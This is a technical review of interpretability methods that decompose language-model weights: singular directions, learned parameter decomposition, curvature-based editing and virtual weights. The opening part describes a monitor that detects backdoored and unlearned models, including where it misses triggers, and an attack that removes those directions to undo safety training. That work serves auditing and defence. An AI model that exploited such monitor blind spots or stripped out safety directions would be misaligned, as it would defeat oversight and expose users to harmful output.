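Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the update's directions to monitor a model while it runs. They take the 20 loudest output directions of the update to each attention-output matrix and each down-projection, or 40 per layer. They record the range of cosines between the model's activations and each direction as the model processes ordinary text. They flag any input whose cosine with a direction falls outside that direction's range, then widen the range to include it.

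The tests covered backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears, and models trained to "unlearn" a topic or suppress harmful output. For the second group, the monitor should flag questions about the removed material.

| Model | Completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor by LoRA, multiple triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
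| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor by poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Trained to block harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The LoRA model with multiple triggers shows a weakness of the method. Its triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in the ordinary text, so the monitor had probably learned to treat them as normal. Detection improved greatly with other trigger words. Any unwanted behaviour that is common in everyday use could go undetected for the same reason.

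The direction most useful for detecting a behaviour isn't always the loudest. In one backdoored model, the direction Zhong and Raghunathan highlight for separating triggered prompts from all others is the 12th strongest in the fourth layer's attention-output update (counting layers from zero). Detection with the 40 loudest directions per layer therefore doesn't show that the behaviour lies in the loudest few. Repeating the test with 40 quieter directions would show how much loudness contributes to detection.

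Attackers can also use the same directions to undo safety training. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed them from the activations and added a short prefix to the prompt, the success rate of attacks on the model trained to block harmful content rose from 9.6% to 82.1%. This is good evidence that the directions affect the behaviour, and it means publishing both sets of weights helps attackers as well as auditors.

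For a broader audit, Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama and had a language model describe what the most extreme cases for each direction had in common. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly ranked Qwen first but put the other two in the wrong order. It also missed topics that were in the training data. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples were political, but no direction had a political description. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that these examples may not have changed the model's behaviour.

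Both auditing methods need the base model. A developer has it, but an outsider may have only the finished weights, whose loudest directions come mostly from pre-training. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their monitor on the finished weights alone. It detected every backdoor in some models and did little better than chance in others.

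## Whether singular directions are the right units

Experiments on loud bands delete, rescale or label singular directions, usually one matrix at a time. This approach depends on what a model has learned being separable along those directions. But the singular value decomposition returns perpendicular directions for any matrix, and nothing in training forces a model's functions to lie along perpendicular directions.

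### Two mechanisms in one matrix

Suppose a matrix has rows (5, 0) and (3, 4), and each row is a separate mechanism, meaning a piece of computation that the model uses as a unit. Mechanism A reads the input along (1, 0) and writes to the first output. Mechanism B reads along (0.6, 0.8) and writes to the second. Both have strength 5, and their input directions are 53 degrees apart. The input (4, −3) triggers only A, and (0, 5) triggers only B.

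The loudest singular direction holds 80% of the energy but matches neither mechanism. Its input direction, (2, 1)/√5, is about 27 degrees from each mechanism's input direction, and its output direction, (1, 1)/√2, is midway between the two mechanisms' output directions.

| Input | Full matrix | Loudest direction only | Loudest direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3), triggers A | (20, 0) | (10, 10) | (10, −10) |
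| (0, 5), triggers B | (0, 20) | (10, 10) | (−10, 10) |

With the loudest direction alone, both inputs give the same output, so a later layer has no information about which mechanism was active. Only the quiet direction distinguishes them. Deleting the loudest direction halves each correct signal and adds a false signal of equal size in the other output. Deletion can therefore do harm by mixing the signals of two mechanisms as well as by removing one, and the deletion experiments described earlier don't separate these effects.

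Mixing is worst when the mechanisms have similar strengths. If A were three times as strong as B, the loudest direction would be within about 3 degrees of A's input direction and 12 degrees of its output direction. The second direction would still be 40 degrees from B's input direction, because it must be perpendicular to the first. A direction far louder than the rest is therefore more likely to match a real mechanism than one in the middle of a smooth tail. The decomposition is certain to recover both mechanisms exactly only if their input directions are perpendicular, their output directions are perpendicular, and their strengths differ.

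A matrix of width 768 has at most 768 singular directions, but a model can fit in more mechanisms than that if their directions are only roughly perpendicular, which is called superposition. Two mechanisms that write to the same output direction also combine into a single singular direction, and no method based on the matrix alone can separate them.

A mechanism may also span several matrices, or several heads within a layer. If six heads share a mechanism, decomposing each head's query-key product would split it into six pieces. Decomposing the query matrix alone would leave out the key matrix, and the resulting spectrum would also depend on how the model happens to divide scale between the two matrices.

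### Learning which parts can be removed

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, has developed a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of parts learned from the model's behaviour, each with one input direction and one output direction. Unlike singular directions, the parts don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

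A second network reads the model's activations and gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays fully on. A part with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere between, and the model's output should stay the same.

The training objective has five terms. Two measure how much the output changes, one with random values of r and the other with values that an adversary chooses to change it most. The third penalises importance, so that few parts are needed at each token. The fourth penalises parts that are important very often, which favours splitting a part that serves two unrelated purposes. The last keeps the sum of the parts close to the original matrix.

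The adversary prevents the method from building a lookup table that reveals nothing about the model. Without any variation in r, the method could invent a new part for every text, make it reproduce the model's output on that text, and mark it as unimportant everywhere else. In the example above, mechanisms A and B pass the adversary's test, because B's part outputs nothing when the input is (4, −3) and so can be on or off. The two singular directions fail because each input requires both of them.

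Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Of the 38,912 parts, about 10,000 were ever important, and an average of 205 were important at each token. Giving the method more parts didn't increase the number it used. Only 15 parts were ever important in the second layer's query matrix, although a matrix of that size can have up to 768 singular directions. If the decomposition is right, most of that matrix's spectrum is incidental to the model's behaviour.

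However, it is only partly right. Running the model with only the important parts raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the model had reached after 12% of its training. The parts also held up only against a weak adversarial search. On a measure that is zero for identical predictions, the output diverged from the original by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, and by 25.3 after 160 steps. Some parts marked as unimportant must therefore matter in combination.

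### What the learned parts do

Many of the parts have a recognisable role. In the second layer, one query part responds to forms of "to be" and works with two key parts, one that responds to "it" and another that responds to "there", "here" and "it". Because both key parts respond to "it", their input directions probably overlap. If they do, perpendicular directions couldn't represent both faithfully. Most query and key parts are spread over several heads.

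Size and importance did coincide in one case. The largest query part and the largest key part in that layer were also important most often, at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, though *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that the match may be a coincidence. Together, the two parts direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. In the last layer, one attention-output part acts much like a constant, and removing it ruins the prediction, probably because it sets the typical size of the activations. Both findings fit the pattern seen with attention sinks, where strong structure can be essential to every text without being specific to any task.

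The method also shows that a few parts can pass a test of sufficiency without fully explaining a prediction. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six parts active, the probability rises to 0.895, but it falls below 0.0005 when an adversary can switch the other parts partly on. A fuller account needs 150 parts, many of which presumably suppress competing words. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers select components with masks and no adversary, which would include the masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained on singular directions.

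VPD takes a lot of compute. Going by the published settings, it processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the model was trained on. The network that assigns importance has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses. The result also depends on the random start. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part to its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts. They think a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

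The VPD paper describes its method as similar to the singular value decomposition, but with parts chosen for their effects on the output. Its experiments compare VPD with transcoders (networks trained to imitate feed-forward layers) but not with singular directions, so it is unclear how much better than singular directions the learned parts would do in the deletion tests used on loud bands.

The method's predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), was tested on toy models, so 67 million weights is a large step up. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) goes further, decomposing activations and weights together, and reports interpretable, editable parts in models as large as Qwen3-8B. It starts from the premise that a matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the one matching the mechanisms the model uses on real text can't be determined from the weights alone.

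### Ordering weights by loss curvature

Another approach keeps fixed directions but ranks them by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move along each direction away from their trained values. Computing curvature exactly is impractical because a matrix with 45 million weights would need a curvature table with 45 million rows and columns.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use an approximation called K-FAC. They run text through the model and collect two much smaller matrices for each weight matrix W. A records how the layer's inputs vary, and G records how the gradients at its output vary. If v is one of A's main directions, with eigenvalue μ, and u is one of G's, with eigenvalue λ, the curvature for the pair is approximately

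λμ

They then write W in terms of these pairs, keep the pairs with the highest curvature until these make up a set share of the total curvature, and delete the rest. For example, if λ is 4 or 1 and μ is 9 or 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first pair has 72% of the total, so a threshold of 60% would keep only that one. This ranking uses the data but not the size of the weight along each pair, whereas ranking by singular value uses only the weights.

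The method averages curvature over many texts. A single memorised passage can have very sharp curvature, because a small change in the weights spoils the exact wording. But each passage has its own sharp directions, so these mostly look flat in the average, while curvature stays high along directions that many texts share.

Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up-projections in three late layers of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published training data, and kept 60% of the curvature. They tested the edit on passages the model could recite word for word. The table compares this edit with deleting singular directions and with BalancedSubnet, which needs examples of the text to be forgotten.

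| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotes recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature pairs deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular directions deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Singular directions did about as well as curvature here. The best singular-value edit changed only one layer, removing half of the gate projection's directions and some from the other two matrices. In the 1-billion-weight version, curvature did better on the quotes. The model recited 27.7% of them after the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% after the singular-value edit. Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to search for the best layers and settings, so both edits rely partly on labelled data.

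The curvature edit had a clearer advantage over the singular-value edit in an image classifier with 86 million weights, trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Both edits reduced recall of the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of those images after the curvature edit and 58.9% after the singular-value edit.

The curvature ranking also separated memorised text from other text more consistently than the singular value ranking did. In one late layer of the language model, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. Singular directions showed no steady trend, and in the last layer the tenth with the largest singular values responded more to memorised text. A large singular value is therefore not a dependable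 sign of shared computation, even though truncating by singular value can work well as an edit.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the singular-value edit works because a matrix's strongest input directions tend to line up with the main directions of its inputs. They didn't test this directly.

### What the curvature edit removed

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
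| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The loss was quite specific. On a harder exam benchmark, the maths score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. By contrast, when Shihab and colleagues deleted loud query and key directions, the most common new mistake was assigning a value to the wrong person or quantity. The two edits may damage different stages of the same task, though one worked example is weak evidence for this.

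It isn't clear why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that few texts require. Both would have low average curvature, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge.

Merullo and colleagues' edits reduced recall of rare facts the most. Accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. This seems to conflict with LASER, in which Sharma and colleagues improved GPT-J's recall of rare facts by deleting directions with small singular values from a late layer. The results may differ because Sharma and colleagues chose whichever edit most improved each task, while Merullo and colleagues chose theirs to stop recitation. The two studies also used different models and ranked directions differently.

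The curvature estimate needs gradients over about 20 million tokens. VPD used several hundred times as many tokens, on a model a hundred times smaller.

### Large weights that help and large weights that don't

Anthropic's interpretability team has tested the link between size and usefulness more directly, but only in a model with 2.9 million weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* scores each virtual weight (the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another) for effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

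For a weight w that affects the score of one output token, effectiveness is

½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the unit the weight comes from and p is the probability of the token. This resembles the output-energy formula, with an extra term for whether the output matters. A weight of 10 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.005 when s is 1. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.125, which is 25 times as much.

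Large weights were useful in some units but not in others. One unit responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights correctly favour Chinese punctuation and characters. Another responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights point to Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. In a third unit, which detects line breaks, the largest positive weights come from the token's position. Position also reaches this unit through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant input, so even large, active weights can be irrelevant to what a unit detects.

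Removing weights in order of effectiveness did far less damage than removing them in order of size. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. About 48% of sampled weights had a positive average effect, but the researchers estimated that keeping the most helpful 2.4% of all weights would retain 90% of the total benefit, and that retaining 99% would take roughly 14%.

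Measuring effectiveness took 537 million tokens. Helpfulness took so much compute to estimate that the researchers did so for only 7,765 of the 331 million virtual weights, using a billion tokens. They did not compare virtual weights with singular directions. Each virtual weight is a product of several matrices, so deleting one virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the stored weights.

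### The case for the singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition has considerable advantages for an auditor with thousands of matrices and little idea of what to look for. It needs no text, gradients or training, and takes seconds for a matrix of width 4,096. Repeating it on the same matrix gives the same answer, apart from the sign of each direction and any near-ties between singular values, whereas VPD's parts differ between runs and curvature depends on the sample of text.

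Mixing is also less of a problem for a whole band than for a single direction. In the two-mechanism example, the two singular directions span the same plane as A and B, so deleting both removes both mechanisms and creates no false signals. Mixing becomes a problem when the cutoff separates directions that share a mechanism.

A blended direction can still be described. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes the value-output products of attention heads in CLIP, a model that links images and text. It describes each singular direction as a sum of a few concepts, whereas earlier work looked for the nearest words. One direction can therefore be given several meanings, but the method doesn't show whether the model uses them together or separately.

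These strengths make the singular value decomposition well suited to a first screening. It can pick out unusual matrices and directions to test, and a method that uses data can then check whether the model depends on those directions. The close result on OLMo-2-7B suggests that ranking by singular value, which takes little compute, will sometimes be good enough. Anyone could use Goodfire's released model to find out when, by measuring how much of each important part lies within the loudest singular directions of its matrix.
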